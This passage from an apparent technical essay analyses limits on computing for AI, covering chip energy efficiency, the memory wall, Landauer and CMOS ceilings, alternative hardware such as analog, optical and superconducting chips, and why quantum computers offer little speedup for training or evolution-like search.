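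Smaller transistors contributed surprisingly little. The names of manufacturing processes exaggerate how small transistors are. In a "3-nanometre" process, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart. A 2022 industry roadmap projects that this distance will shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in both directions, 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area.

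Chipmakers can also put more silicon in one package. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, joins two processor dies (Tom's Hardware) and has 336 billion transistors (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops*, 2026). That is about four times as many as the H100 has, and using two dies accounts for one of those two doublings. Joining the dies shortens the connections, which saves energy, but the buyer still pays for twice as much silicon.

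Much of the recent progress in chip efficiency has come from using shorter numbers. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), each Rubin chip draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, compared with about 1 kilowatt for the Blackwell B200. With 16-bit numbers, Rubin's peak efficiency works out to 1.7 × 10¹² to 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, no better than the B200's 2.2 × 10¹², but with 4-bit numbers Rubin is about twice as efficient. Since the H100 of 2022, 16-bit efficiency has risen by at most 60 percent, whereas four years at the usual rate would have nearly quadrupled it.

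### Why faster arithmetic is not enough

Moving a number usually takes far more energy than doing arithmetic with it. According to estimates that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6, and reading one bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, roughly the energy of 500 operations.

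It also takes time. A program's *arithmetic intensity* is the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. In the roofline model, which *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) explains, this determines how fast the program can run:

speed = the smaller of peak speed and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Nvidia lists Rubin's peak speed as 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and its memory bandwidth as 19.2 trillion bytes per second, so the chip can do about 208 FLOP in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. Any program that does fewer FLOP per byte leaves some of the arithmetic units idle.

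Suppose a Rubin chip runs a language model with 100 billion parameters for one user. At 2 bytes per parameter, the chip has to read 200 billion bytes for every token, which takes about 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic for each token is 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte, and takes 0.05 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle 99.5 percent of the time, and doubling their speed would barely shorten the time per token.

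The usual solution is to serve many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for everyone's next token, so the intensity rises with the number of users and reaches 208 FLOP per byte with 208 users. The energy needed to read the parameters falls from 40 picojoules per FLOP to about 0.19, which is close to the energy of the arithmetic. Training processes many thousands of tokens together and benefits in the same way. But a model also stores data about each user's conversation, which the chip must read separately for each user. Long conversations therefore keep the intensity low however many users share the chip.

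Researchers have called the lag of memory behind arithmetic the *memory wall* since 1995, according to *AI and Memory Wall* (2024). Memory has recently caught up somewhat with 16-bit arithmetic. Bandwidth rose from 3.35 trillion bytes per second on the H100 to 8 trillion on the B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The computation needed per byte moved from memory to keep the 16-bit units busy has fallen from about 295 FLOP on the H100 to 275 on the B200 and 208 on Rubin. With 4-bit numbers, it has risen from about 1,100 FLOP on the B200 to 1,800 on Rubin.

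Better memory and networking may still bring large gains. Nvidia projects that a Rubin system will generate up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell system on one demanding workload. That is a vendor's best case, but most of the projected gain can't come from faster 16-bit arithmetic, because Rubin's is no more efficient than Blackwell's.

### The physical limits

The best-known physical limit on computing comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing information must produce heat. A memory cell that could hold 0 or 1 ends up holding 0 whatever it held before, so the cell has fewer possible states. The second law of thermodynamics requires its surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the cell loses, and this takes the form of heat:

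minimum energy per erased bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the result is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An H100 at its peak uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, enough to erase 250 million bits at Landauer's limit. A single FLOP erases many bits, but far fewer than that. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) estimates that the best logic gates use about 100,000 times the limit, and adds that the limit applies only to very slow operations.

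Ordinary transistors will probably stop improving long before they reach it. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient *CMOS*, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips, could become. Transistors and wires both use energy, so their model adds the two:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance × length × wires × voltage²)

*Capacitance* here means how much charge each metre of wire holds per volt. The inputs are ranges for an ideal chip that does 4-bit arithmetic:

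| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy to switch one transistor | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistors switched per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 20 to 200 picofarads |
| Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest energy per switch is about ten times Landauer's limit, because a transistor working at the limit would constantly flip by accident. Transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP at the logarithmic midpoint of their ranges.

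Lowering the voltage offers some of the largest energy savings, because the energy lost in wires falls with the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and running them at 0.1 volts would cut that loss 49-fold. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage it carries only about four times as much current when switched on as when switched off, so a large circuit would make constant errors. Ho and colleagues think that correcting these errors would use up the savings.

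Combining all the ranges gives a ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers. Dividing by 16, because multipliers grow with the square of the number of bits, gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit numbers. That is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with a standard deviation of a factor of 5. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, chips would reach this ceiling about 16 years after the H100, around 2038.

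Rubin has not brought that date closer. At its peak it performs between 1.5 × 10¹³ and 1.9 × 10¹³ 4-bit FLOP per joule, and the 4-bit ceiling is still 240 to 310 times higher. It performs at least ten times as many operations per joule as the H100 does in 16-bit arithmetic, but each operation is much smaller. Chips can't repeat the switch from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, so from now on they have to improve by using less energy for the same operation.

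The ceiling is also optimistic because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. In the example with 208 users, reading parameters from today's memory takes 0.19 picojoules per FLOP. Even if arithmetic used no energy, the chip would perform only about 5 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, a sixtieth of the 16-bit ceiling. Reaching the ceiling would therefore also require far more energy-efficient memory.

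For now, a chip costs its buyer more than the electricity to run it. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, a tenth of its purchase price. But if chips became nearly free, electricity would be the main cost of computation. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules, enough for 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the H100's efficiency or 10²² at the 16-bit ceiling. Even with free hardware, getting more than 10²² FLOP per dollar would require cheaper electricity or a different technology to replace CMOS.

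### The energy needed to repeat evolution

These figures also show how much energy it would take to perform the 10⁴¹ FLOP in Cotra's estimate of evolution's total. A data centre of Rubin chips has a peak of about 1.6 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule on Nvidia's specifications, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10¹² as a round figure for 2026:

10⁴¹ FLOP ÷ 10¹² FLOP per joule = 10²⁹ joules

About 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight reach Earth each year, including the 30 percent or so that it reflects.

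| Efficiency | FLOP per joule | Energy for 10⁴¹ FLOP | Years of all sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2026 | 10¹² | 10²⁹ joules | 18,000 |
| Human brain, central estimate | 5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁷ joules | 360 |
| CMOS ceiling, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ joules | 63 |
| CMOS ceiling, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ joules | 4 |

Even the energy in the last row is far more than people could supply. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). At that rate, they would take about 12 million years to use the amount in the last row.

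Better chips can't make a full repetition of evolution practical, but a more efficient search might. The search along a smooth path in MacKay's model took 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP. On today's chips, that would use as much electricity as the world's data centres use in about 230,000 years at the 2025 rate. At the 4-bit ceiling, it would use 49 years' worth. The more efficient search cuts electricity use by a factor of 250,000, while moving from today's chips to the 4-bit ceiling cuts it by a factor of less than 5,000.

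Landauer's limit, by comparison, is hardly an obstacle. If each FLOP erased a single bit at the minimum energy, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth in half an hour. No one knows how to build such a machine, but researchers keep looking for alternatives to ordinary transistors because today's chips are so far from the limit.

### Alternatives to ordinary chips

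Ho and colleagues' ceiling doesn't apply to chips that compute with analog signals or light, keep memory and logic together, or recover the energy they use. Few of these chips have been used outside the laboratory. In *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake lists the designs that have seen real deployment: GPUs, Google's and Amazon's matrix chips, Cerebras's wafer-sized chips and Groq's processors. All of them are digital and use CMOS transistors.

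Most alternatives make one part of the work much more efficient, so the overall gain depends on how much energy that part used before. If it used a fraction *f* of the total and becomes *s* times as efficient, then:

overall gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

At its peak, an H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, of which the arithmetic takes roughly 0.15, or a fifth. If the arithmetic used no energy, the chip would be only about 27 percent more efficient.

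*Analog in-memory computing* aims to reduce the larger share, the energy used to move data. Each memory cell stores a parameter as an electrical conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, so each cell's current equals its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up on a shared wire. This multiplies the inputs by the parameters and sums the results without moving the parameters. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee, 2026) estimates how much energy is saved by bringing computation closer to data in general. If moving data takes 100 times as much energy as computing with it, the paper estimates a tenfold saving if the energy of movement grows with the square of distance, but no saving if it grows in proportion to distance.

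In 2023 IBM demonstrated an analog chip with 35 million memory cells that ran speech-recognition models at up to 12.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. That is somewhat better than Rubin's peak with 8-bit numbers, even though IBM used a much older manufacturing process. But a model with 100 billion parameters would fill nearly 3,000 such chips even with one cell per parameter. Analog currents are also noisy, and the circuits that convert them to digital numbers use more energy with every extra bit of precision. Ordinary chips already save much of the energy needed to move parameters by serving many users at once, so analog chips have the largest advantage in devices with a single user, such as phones and robots.

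*Optical computing* uses light, which can carry data a long way with little loss and without charging a wire. Light can also do arithmetic, because passing a beam through a partly transparent element multiplies its brightness by a fixed factor. In 2025 the company Lightmatter described an optical processor that ran standard image and language models. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 8 × 10¹¹ per joule, which is less efficient than an H100. The data starts and ends in electronic memory, so the machine has to convert electrical signals into light and back, which takes energy. Optical links between chips are more promising, because data moving between chips has to travel some distance anyway.

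*Neuromorphic* chips are designed to avoid unnecessary work. Like neurons, their units send brief signals only when something changes, and each unit keeps its memory close by. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and performed more than 15 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule in Intel's tests. The test network suited the hardware because most of its connections were missing and most of its units were inactive. A dense language model has much less work to skip. Training is also difficult, because a unit that either fires or does not has no smooth slope for gradient descent to follow.

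The CMOS ceiling is based on the assumption that a chip loses nearly all the energy in a wire or transistor each time it switches. In *reversible computing*, a circuit charges and discharges its wires gradually, so it can recover most of that energy. Running ten times slower cuts the loss about tenfold. In principle, a computer that never erased information could go below Landauer's limit. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported that a test chip had recovered part of the energy its circuits used.

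Slower chips do less work in the same time. If an H100 ran at half speed and used half as much energy per operation, its owner would cut the five-year electricity bill for the same work from $3,000 to $1,500. But finishing that work on time would require a second chip, which costs about $30,000. Reversible computing will make economic sense only when chips are much cheaper relative to the electricity they use. Slower circuits also leak current for longer during each operation, which cancels the energy savings at low enough speeds.

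Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance, so their wires waste almost no energy, but they work only at around 4 degrees above absolute zero. By the laws of thermodynamics, removing one joule of heat at that temperature takes at least 70 joules of work, and real refrigerators need several hundred or more. Cold circuits have a lower Landauer limit, but the energy needed to run even an ideal refrigerator exactly cancels this advantage. Superconducting circuits can therefore save energy only by operating closer to the limit than transistors do.

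In 2020 researchers at Yokohama National University demonstrated a simple 4-bit microprocessor with more than 20,000 superconducting junctions. They estimated that its circuits would use 80 times less energy than comparable transistor circuits, even counting refrigeration. Size is the larger obstacle, because Rubin has more than ten million times as many transistors as this chip has junctions, and superconducting memory is far too bulky to hold a large model. If the parameters stayed in ordinary memory at room temperature, the system would still need the energy to read and transfer them.

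*Thermodynamic computing* uses the random jitter of electrical circuits, which other chips are designed to suppress. Some AI methods need huge numbers of random samples, which take a digital chip a lot of arithmetic to produce but which a noisy circuit can produce directly. The start-up Extropic estimated in 2025 that its design could match a GPU on a simple image-generation task using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The estimate came from modelling a future system, and the images were tiny. A language model uses randomness only to pick each token, after billions of multiplications, so even a perfect source of random numbers would save almost no energy. For a large gain, researchers would have to invent a different kind of model that does most of its computation by sampling, and then show that it can compete with today's models.

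## Whether quantum computers would change the constraints

Most alternatives to ordinary chips would make each operation cheaper. A quantum computer's operations are slower and more expensive than an ordinary chip's, but for some problems it needs far fewer of them. If search or learning were among those problems, producing intelligence might take many orders of magnitude less computation.

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A *qubit* has two numbers called *amplitudes*, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, with probabilities equal to the squared sizes of the amplitudes, and destroys the amplitudes. A group of *n* qubits has an amplitude for every string of *n* bits, so 50 qubits have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes.

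A single operation can change all of these amplitudes, but a measurement returns only one string. If every string has the same amplitude, the result is no better than a random guess. People often say that a quantum computer tries every answer at once, which describes the operation but leaves out the measurement.

Quantum computers are useful because amplitudes can be negative, which lets them cancel each other. This is called *interference*. One standard operation turns a qubit that is certainly 0 into one with amplitudes of 0.71 for both 0 and 1, so measuring it would give either result with equal probability, like tossing a fair coin. Applying the operation again instead of measuring makes the qubit certainly 0, because the two contributions to the amplitude for 1 are +0.5 and −0.5, whereas a second coin toss would still give a random result. A quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes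 for wrong answers cancel even though nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, and researchers know how to do this for only some problems.

### Grover's algorithm

In 1996 Lov Grover found a way to do it for search. Suppose that one of *N* candidates passes a test and nothing about the others hints at which one. An ordinary computer needs about *N*/2 tests on average. Grover's algorithm works like this:

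1. Give every candidate the same amplitude, 1/√*N*.
2. Run the test on all the candidates together, and flip the sign of the amplitude of the one that passes.
3. Replace every amplitude *a* with (2 × the average amplitude) − *a*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 0.79 × √*N* times, then measure.

With four candidates, the amplitudes start at 0.5. Flipping the right one to −0.5 lowers the average to 0.25. Step 3 then turns the three wrong amplitudes into 0 and the right one into 1. With a million candidates, the right amplitude starts at 0.001 and grows by about 0.002 per round at first. It gets close to 1 after 785 rounds, and further rounds would shrink it again.

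This is a *quadratic speedup*, and no quantum algorithm can do much better. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved this in 1997 by comparing two runs of the same algorithm, one in which no candidate passes and one in which candidate *x* does. Each test adds at most twice the size of the amplitude on *x* to the difference between the runs. The squares of the *N* amplitudes add up to 1, so the average size of an amplitude is at most 1/√*N*. After *T* tests, the difference, averaged over all possible *x*, is at most 2*T*/√*N*. The algorithm can't reliably tell the runs apart until this difference is close to 1, which takes on the order of √*N* tests.

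Grover's algorithm also gains less from extra machines than ordinary search does. Ten thousand ordinary computers can divide a list between them and finish 10,000 times sooner than one, but 10,000 quantum computers finish only 100 times sooner, because each one's search time falls with the square root of its share of the list. Christof Zalka showed in 1999 that there is no better way to divide the work.

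### Why quantum operations are slow

*Mind the gaps* (Eisert and Preskill, 2025) reports that the best quantum computers make errors in about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of two-qubit operations. A computation with thousands of operations will therefore almost certainly go wrong. Engineers can't protect a qubit by keeping copies of it, because quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown state.

*Error correction* spreads the state of one *logical qubit* over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly measures whether groups of neighbouring qubits agree, which shows where errors have happened without revealing the logical qubit's value. If physical errors are rare enough, using more physical qubits makes logical errors as rare as needed.

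Error correction takes a lot of hardware and time. A *Toffoli gate* flips one bit if two others are both 1, and is a building block for ordinary logic. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this gate takes about 170 microseconds in the leading design for superconducting qubits. One step of an ordinary processor takes about a third of a nanosecond, so the quantum gate is around 500,000 times slower.

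A quantum computer can make up for this only if the problem is large enough. Suppose that it needs *M* tests, each taking time *t*_Q, where an ordinary computer needs *M*^*d* tests, each taking *t*_C. The speedup is quadratic if *d* is 2, cubic if it is 3 and quartic if it is 4. If parallel processors make the ordinary computer *S* times faster, the two finish together after:

break-even time = *t*_Q × (*S* × *t*_Q ÷ *t*_C)^(1/(*d* − 1))

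Babbush and colleagues apply this to *simulated annealing*, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum. For a problem with 512 variables, one step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on an ordinary processor.

| Speedup | *S* = 1 | *S* = 1,000 | *S* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
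| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic row describes a known algorithm for this problem. The other two show how much a better algorithm would help.

*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) reaches the same conclusion under more generous assumptions about the quantum computer. The assumed machine has 10,000 logical qubits and takes 10 microseconds per gate, but performs only about 10,500 16-bit multiplications per second. A single custom chip with as many transistors as Nvidia's A100 performs 550 trillion per second. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer can overtake that chip within two weeks only if each test consists of at most 68 elementary logic operations. If each test required a single 16-bit multiplication, breaking even would take about two months. Against 100,000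 such chips, as many as a large training run uses, it would take around 16,000 years.

### A quantum version of evolution's search

Eric Baum roughly estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived. If evolution had tested creatures at random until one succeeded, Grover's algorithm could do the same search with about the square root of that number of tests, or 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰.

*Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina et al., 2025) estimates that, for the same money, quantum computers are about 10¹³ times slower than GPUs. The quadratic speedup from Grover's algorithm makes up for this once a search has more than 10²⁶ candidates, and evolution's search had at least 10³⁰ candidates. The difficulty is how long the search would take, because Grover's algorithm has to run its tests one after another.

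Each test would also have to be *coherent*, meaning that the whole fitness evaluation happens inside the quantum computer and leaves no record outside it. Any record would act as a measurement and spoil the interference. Engineers therefore couldn't test candidates in robot bodies, and the computer would have to undo its intermediate calculations after every test, which roughly doubles the work.

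Suppose that each candidate is as simple as a nematode. At Cotra's rate of 10⁴ FLOP/s, simulating its nervous system for a million seconds, or about twelve days, takes 10¹⁰ FLOP. Hoefler and colleagues' quantum computer performs about 10⁴ operations per second, so it would take as long as the worm does:

10¹⁵ tests × 10⁶ seconds = 10²¹ seconds

That is about 30 trillion years, or 2,000 times the age of the universe. Running 10²⁰ tests would take 100,000 times longer. Even if each test needed only 100 Toffoli gates, far too few to simulate any animal, 10¹⁵ tests would take about 500,000 years.

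Using more quantum computers wouldn't make the search practical. In a year, each one could run only about 30 tests in a row, enough to search between 1,000 and 2,000 candidate worms, so searching 10³⁰ candidates in that time would take nearly 10²⁷ quantum computers. Ordinary chips would have to simulate all 10³⁰ worms, but about 10¹⁸ H100s could do that in a year, so the quantum search would need several hundred million times as many machines.

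Even this comparison is too favourable to quantum computers, because evolution doesn't test creatures at random. Grover's algorithm would cut the 10³⁰ guesses for the lock with a 100-bit combination to about 10¹⁵, but nobody would need it if the lock clicked at each correct bit. Evolution had similar feedback, since each generation started from creatures that already worked. There are about 10^(1.8 billion) possible genomes as long as the human one. A Grover search through all of them would take about 10^(900 million) tests, while evolution needed no more than 10⁴⁰.

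A quantum computer could search as evolution does, using Grover's algorithm only to find each next improvement. If one mutation in a million is an improvement, finding it would take about 800 tests instead of a million. But the improvements would still have to be found one after another, and anything that makes good proposals more common reduces the benefit. If a language model's proposals succeed 1 percent of the time, Grover's algorithm cuts the number of tests from 100 to about 8, which can't make up for quantum operations being billions of times slower.

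Gundlach and colleagues add that Grover's algorithm easily fails when the test gives random results, as natural selection does. A simulation could avoid this by fixing its random numbers in advance, but a poor candidate might then pass by luck, so each test would have to simulate several lives.

### Quantum algorithms for learning

Gradient descent doesn't search through a list, so speeding it up requires other quantum algorithms. Most of the arithmetic in training a language model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices takes about *N*³ steps with the usual method and about *N*² with a quantum one. If each quantum step is effectively 10¹³ times slower, the quantum method is faster only when *N* is above 10¹³, and the matrices in today's models have tens of thousands of rows.

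Much larger speedups are possible in theory. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for solving *N* linear equations in time that grows only as a power of log *N*. Many proposals for quantum machine learning build on it. The algorithm stores the solution in the amplitudes of the qubits' quantum state, so 30 qubits can hold a billion unknowns.

The algorithm requires that each equation involve only a few unknowns and that small errors in the input not cause large errors in the solution. Measuring those 30 qubits returns just 30 bits, and reading all billion unknowns would take at least about a billion runs, which cancels the speedup. The algorithm is therefore useful mainly for finding a single property of the solution, such as an average.

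Loading the data is also slow. Hoefler and colleagues' quantum computer would read a billion bits per second, one ten-thousandth as fast as an ordinary chip. At that rate, reading 10 trillion tokens of text once would take about two days. But many of these algorithms use the whole dataset in superposition at every step, so without a special memory, the computer would have to load it again each time. A thousand steps would take more than five years.

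The proposed solution is *quantum random access memory* (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up many entries in superposition. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an error-corrected version may be as hard to build as the quantum computer itself, or may be impossible.

Some of the apparent speedup also came from an unfair comparison. A quantum algorithm for recommending products seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary one, but it assumed the data was already in a special memory. In 2018 Ewin Tang gave an ordinary algorithm a similar advantage by letting it pick entries at random, with large entries more likely, and found that it was only polynomially slower than the quantum one. Tang and others extended this result to many problems in linear algebra.

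Kerenidis (2026) points out in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* that these ordinary algorithms seem slower in practice than the standard methods people use, so quantum algorithms may still have a real advantage over those methods. Showing this would take a large, fast quantum computer and efficient QRAM.

Another approach is to train a quantum circuit like a neural network, with an ordinary computer adjusting the circuit's settings to reduce the error. For a typical randomly initialised circuit, the gradient shrinks exponentially as qubits are added, a problem known as a *barren plateau*. If the squared gradient is around 1/2ⁿ for *n* qubits, detecting it above the randomness of the measurements takes about 2ⁿ runs, or 10¹⁵ for 50 qubits. Researchers have designed circuits that avoid this problem, but ordinary computers can often simulate those circuits efficiently.

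Kerenidis, who also works at the company Quantum Signals, proposes a circuit that is both trainable and hard to simulate. Simulating one query at the suggested size takes about 10¹⁵ operations, but an H100 can perform that many in about a second. No one knows whether such circuits would learn anything useful.

Quantum circuits lack an equivalent of backpropagation. The standard method for finding a circuit's gradient needs two evaluations for every adjustable setting, so a circuit with a billion settings would need two billion evaluations. Kerenidis's method needs fewer, but the number still grows with the size of the circuit.

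### A proof about memory and an estimate of training time

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) shows that quantum computers can have an enormous memory advantage when processing ordinary data. It considers a machine that sees one random sample at a time and can't store them all. The quantum algorithm uses each sample to make a small change to its qubits, then discards the sample. Together, these changes gradually approximate the superposed access to the data that QRAM would have provided.

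A quantum computer can provably learn to sort items into two classes with a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log *D*, where *D* is the number of features in the data. An ordinary computer needs memory that grows almost in proportion to *D*, however much time it has. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard for ordinary computers.

In simulations using film reviews and single-cell measurements of gene activity, quantum computers with fewer than 60 logical qubits performed the same tasks as ordinary methods that used 10,000 to a million times as much memory. The problems were small enough for the simulations to run on ordinary computers.

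This result is strong evidence that quantum computers can sometimes help with ordinary data. But the method does little to reduce the computation needed for training, because the quantum computer still has to process about as many samples as there are items in the dataset. A billion samples would take at least a billion reliable operations. The proof covers simple linear classifiers and related methods, not deep networks. Developers can afford enough memory to store their training data, so the method would be most useful for data streams too large to store, such as those from particle colliders.

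Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, looked at training time directly. They studied a 2024 proposal by Junyu Liu and colleagues that rewrites 100 steps of gradient descent as one large set of linear equations, which a quantum computer then solves. Wolf and colleagues added the costs in stages, assuming that only 100 parameters need to be read out at the end:

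| What the comparison includes | Parameters at break-even | Time at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | 10³ | 10⁹ seconds (30 years) |
| Also loading the input and reading the result | 10⁶ | 10¹⁹ seconds (300 billion years) |
| All of training, compared with ordinary gradient descent | 10²¹ | over 10²⁰ seconds (3 trillion years) |

Reading the result takes a long time because each measurement destroys the solution, and the solver must run again to produce another. Recovering 100 parameters to within 1 percent takes about 10¹⁰ runs.

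In the last comparison, the quantum method also needs an ordinary computer to calculate the gradient for every parameter once before it can set up the equations. Ordinary gradient descent calculates the gradient 100 times, once for each step. Even if the quantum computer solved the equations instantly, the method could therefore reduce the computation by a factor of at most about 100.

These times are rough estimates, and two of the assumptions behind them favor the quantum computer. Wolf and colleagues compare it with a single processor that performs 10⁹ FLOP/s, while a modern GPU is hundreds of thousands of times faster. With a faster ordinary computer, the model would have to be even larger for the quantum computer to break even. They also assume that quantum gates take 10 nanoseconds, a thousandth of the time that Hoefler and colleagues assume.

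A better solver could change the result more. The running time of the solver in the estimate grows with the square of the required precision, while that of newer solvers barely grows. If the other factors in their running times were similar, newer solvers could be several hundred thousand times faster in this example, but the quantum part would still take hundreds of thousands of years or more.

### Where large speedups are real

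Quantum computers have their clearest advantage in simulating other quantum systems. Describing 100 interacting two-state particles exactly takes about 10³⁰ amplitudes, too many for any ordinary computer to store, but 100 logical qubits can represent the particles' state directly. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) gives the example of cooling a quantum system until it settles into a local minimum of energy. A quantum computer can simulate this efficiently. An ordinary computer could do so only if ordinary computers could efficiently do everything quantum computers can, which most researchers doubt.

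Holzmann (2026), in *From Promise to Practice*, expects the most useful applications in chemistry to involve *strongly correlated* electrons, which affect one another so much that the usual approximations fail. Some catalysts and superconductors contain such electrons. For many other molecules, approximate methods on ordinary computers are already good enough. If brains relied on large-scale quantum effects, as Kurian conjectures, quantum computers might also be the best machines for simulating brains. They have no such advantage in simulating the usual models of neurons.

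Some algebraic problems also allow large speedups. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers by turning the task into finding the period of a repeating sequence. Interference makes the period easy to find, because the amplitudes for the right period add up and the others cancel.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Unreleased Claude models found it, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto 2026). Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai 2026), explains that for lattices of a fixed rank, the running time grows roughly as *n*^(log *n*), where *n* measures the size of the algebraic structure. If *n* is 256 and the constants are 1, that is about 10¹⁹ steps, compared with 10⁷⁷ for an algorithm that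 takes 2ⁿ. But the time also grows exponentially with a power of the rank. The result doesn't break lattice-based encryption (Ryan 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

A stronger claim, that a quantum algorithm could solve lattice problems in polynomial time, failed earlier in the year. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that no repair to the analysis could make Simon's proposed algorithm work.

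Shor's algorithm and the lattice algorithm both depend on exact mathematical patterns in the problems they solve. Nobody has found a comparable pattern in training a neural network on text, or in the fitness of an evolving brain.

### The hardware, and what would change the picture

In October 2025 the most capable quantum computers could run fewer than 10,000 two-qubit operations in one computation, according to Eisert and Preskill. They expect broadly useful machines to need about 10¹². *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (July 2026) gives a similar range of 10⁹ to 10¹² for broad practical use, and suggests that some specialised applications could begin at a million. Even if each fitness test took only one operation, running 10¹⁵ tests would take a thousand times as many operations as a 10¹²-operation machine could run in one computation.

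Error correction has begun to work on a small scale. Google stored one logical qubit on a superconducting chip and roughly halved its error rate each time it moved to the next larger code. Other groups have run circuits with 48 logical qubits on 280 atoms and 12 logical qubits on 56 ions. Those circuits included only a few rounds of error checks, and the researchers threw away runs in which they detected errors. Discarding runs won't work for long computations, because nearly every run would contain a detected error.

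Newer error-correcting codes need fewer physical qubits. One protects 12 logical qubits with a block of 144 physical qubits, while the standard code of the same strength and block size protects only one. This makes a large machine easier to build, but doesn't by itself make its gates faster.

Much faster gates would help, because the break-even time for a quadratic speedup falls with the square of gate speed. Babbush and colleagues calculate that gates 1,000 times faster would cut the break-even time for simulated annealing from 880 years to 7.7 hours. Against classical computers with a million-fold parallel speedup, however, break-even would still take most of a year.

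A better algorithm could help even more. A quartic speedup for a common step in training or search might be practical without faster gates, if the step used little data and had a short output. Bennett's proof rules this out for unstructured search, so the algorithm would have to use some structure in the problem. The lattice result shows that AI models can now find new quantum algorithms, so such a discovery is more likely than the slow progress of quantum machine learning would suggest. But AI models can also look for better algorithms for ordinary computers, and one of those could remove the quantum advantage, as Tang's did.

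## How fast total computing capacity can grow

Quantum computers are unlikely to help soon, so larger training runs need more chips, better chips or more time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

A forum post called *Slowdown After 2028* has figures that show how much of this came from hardware. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. That is about 19 times as many chips, each about 8 times as fast. Epoch AI finds that runs have also become 1.4 times longer each year. As annual factors:

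2.1 (more chips) × 1.7 (better chips) × 1.4 (longer runs) ≈ 5

The split is approximate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also finds that growth came mainly from larger machines, but Epoch AI estimates that the speed of leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 3.6-fold here.

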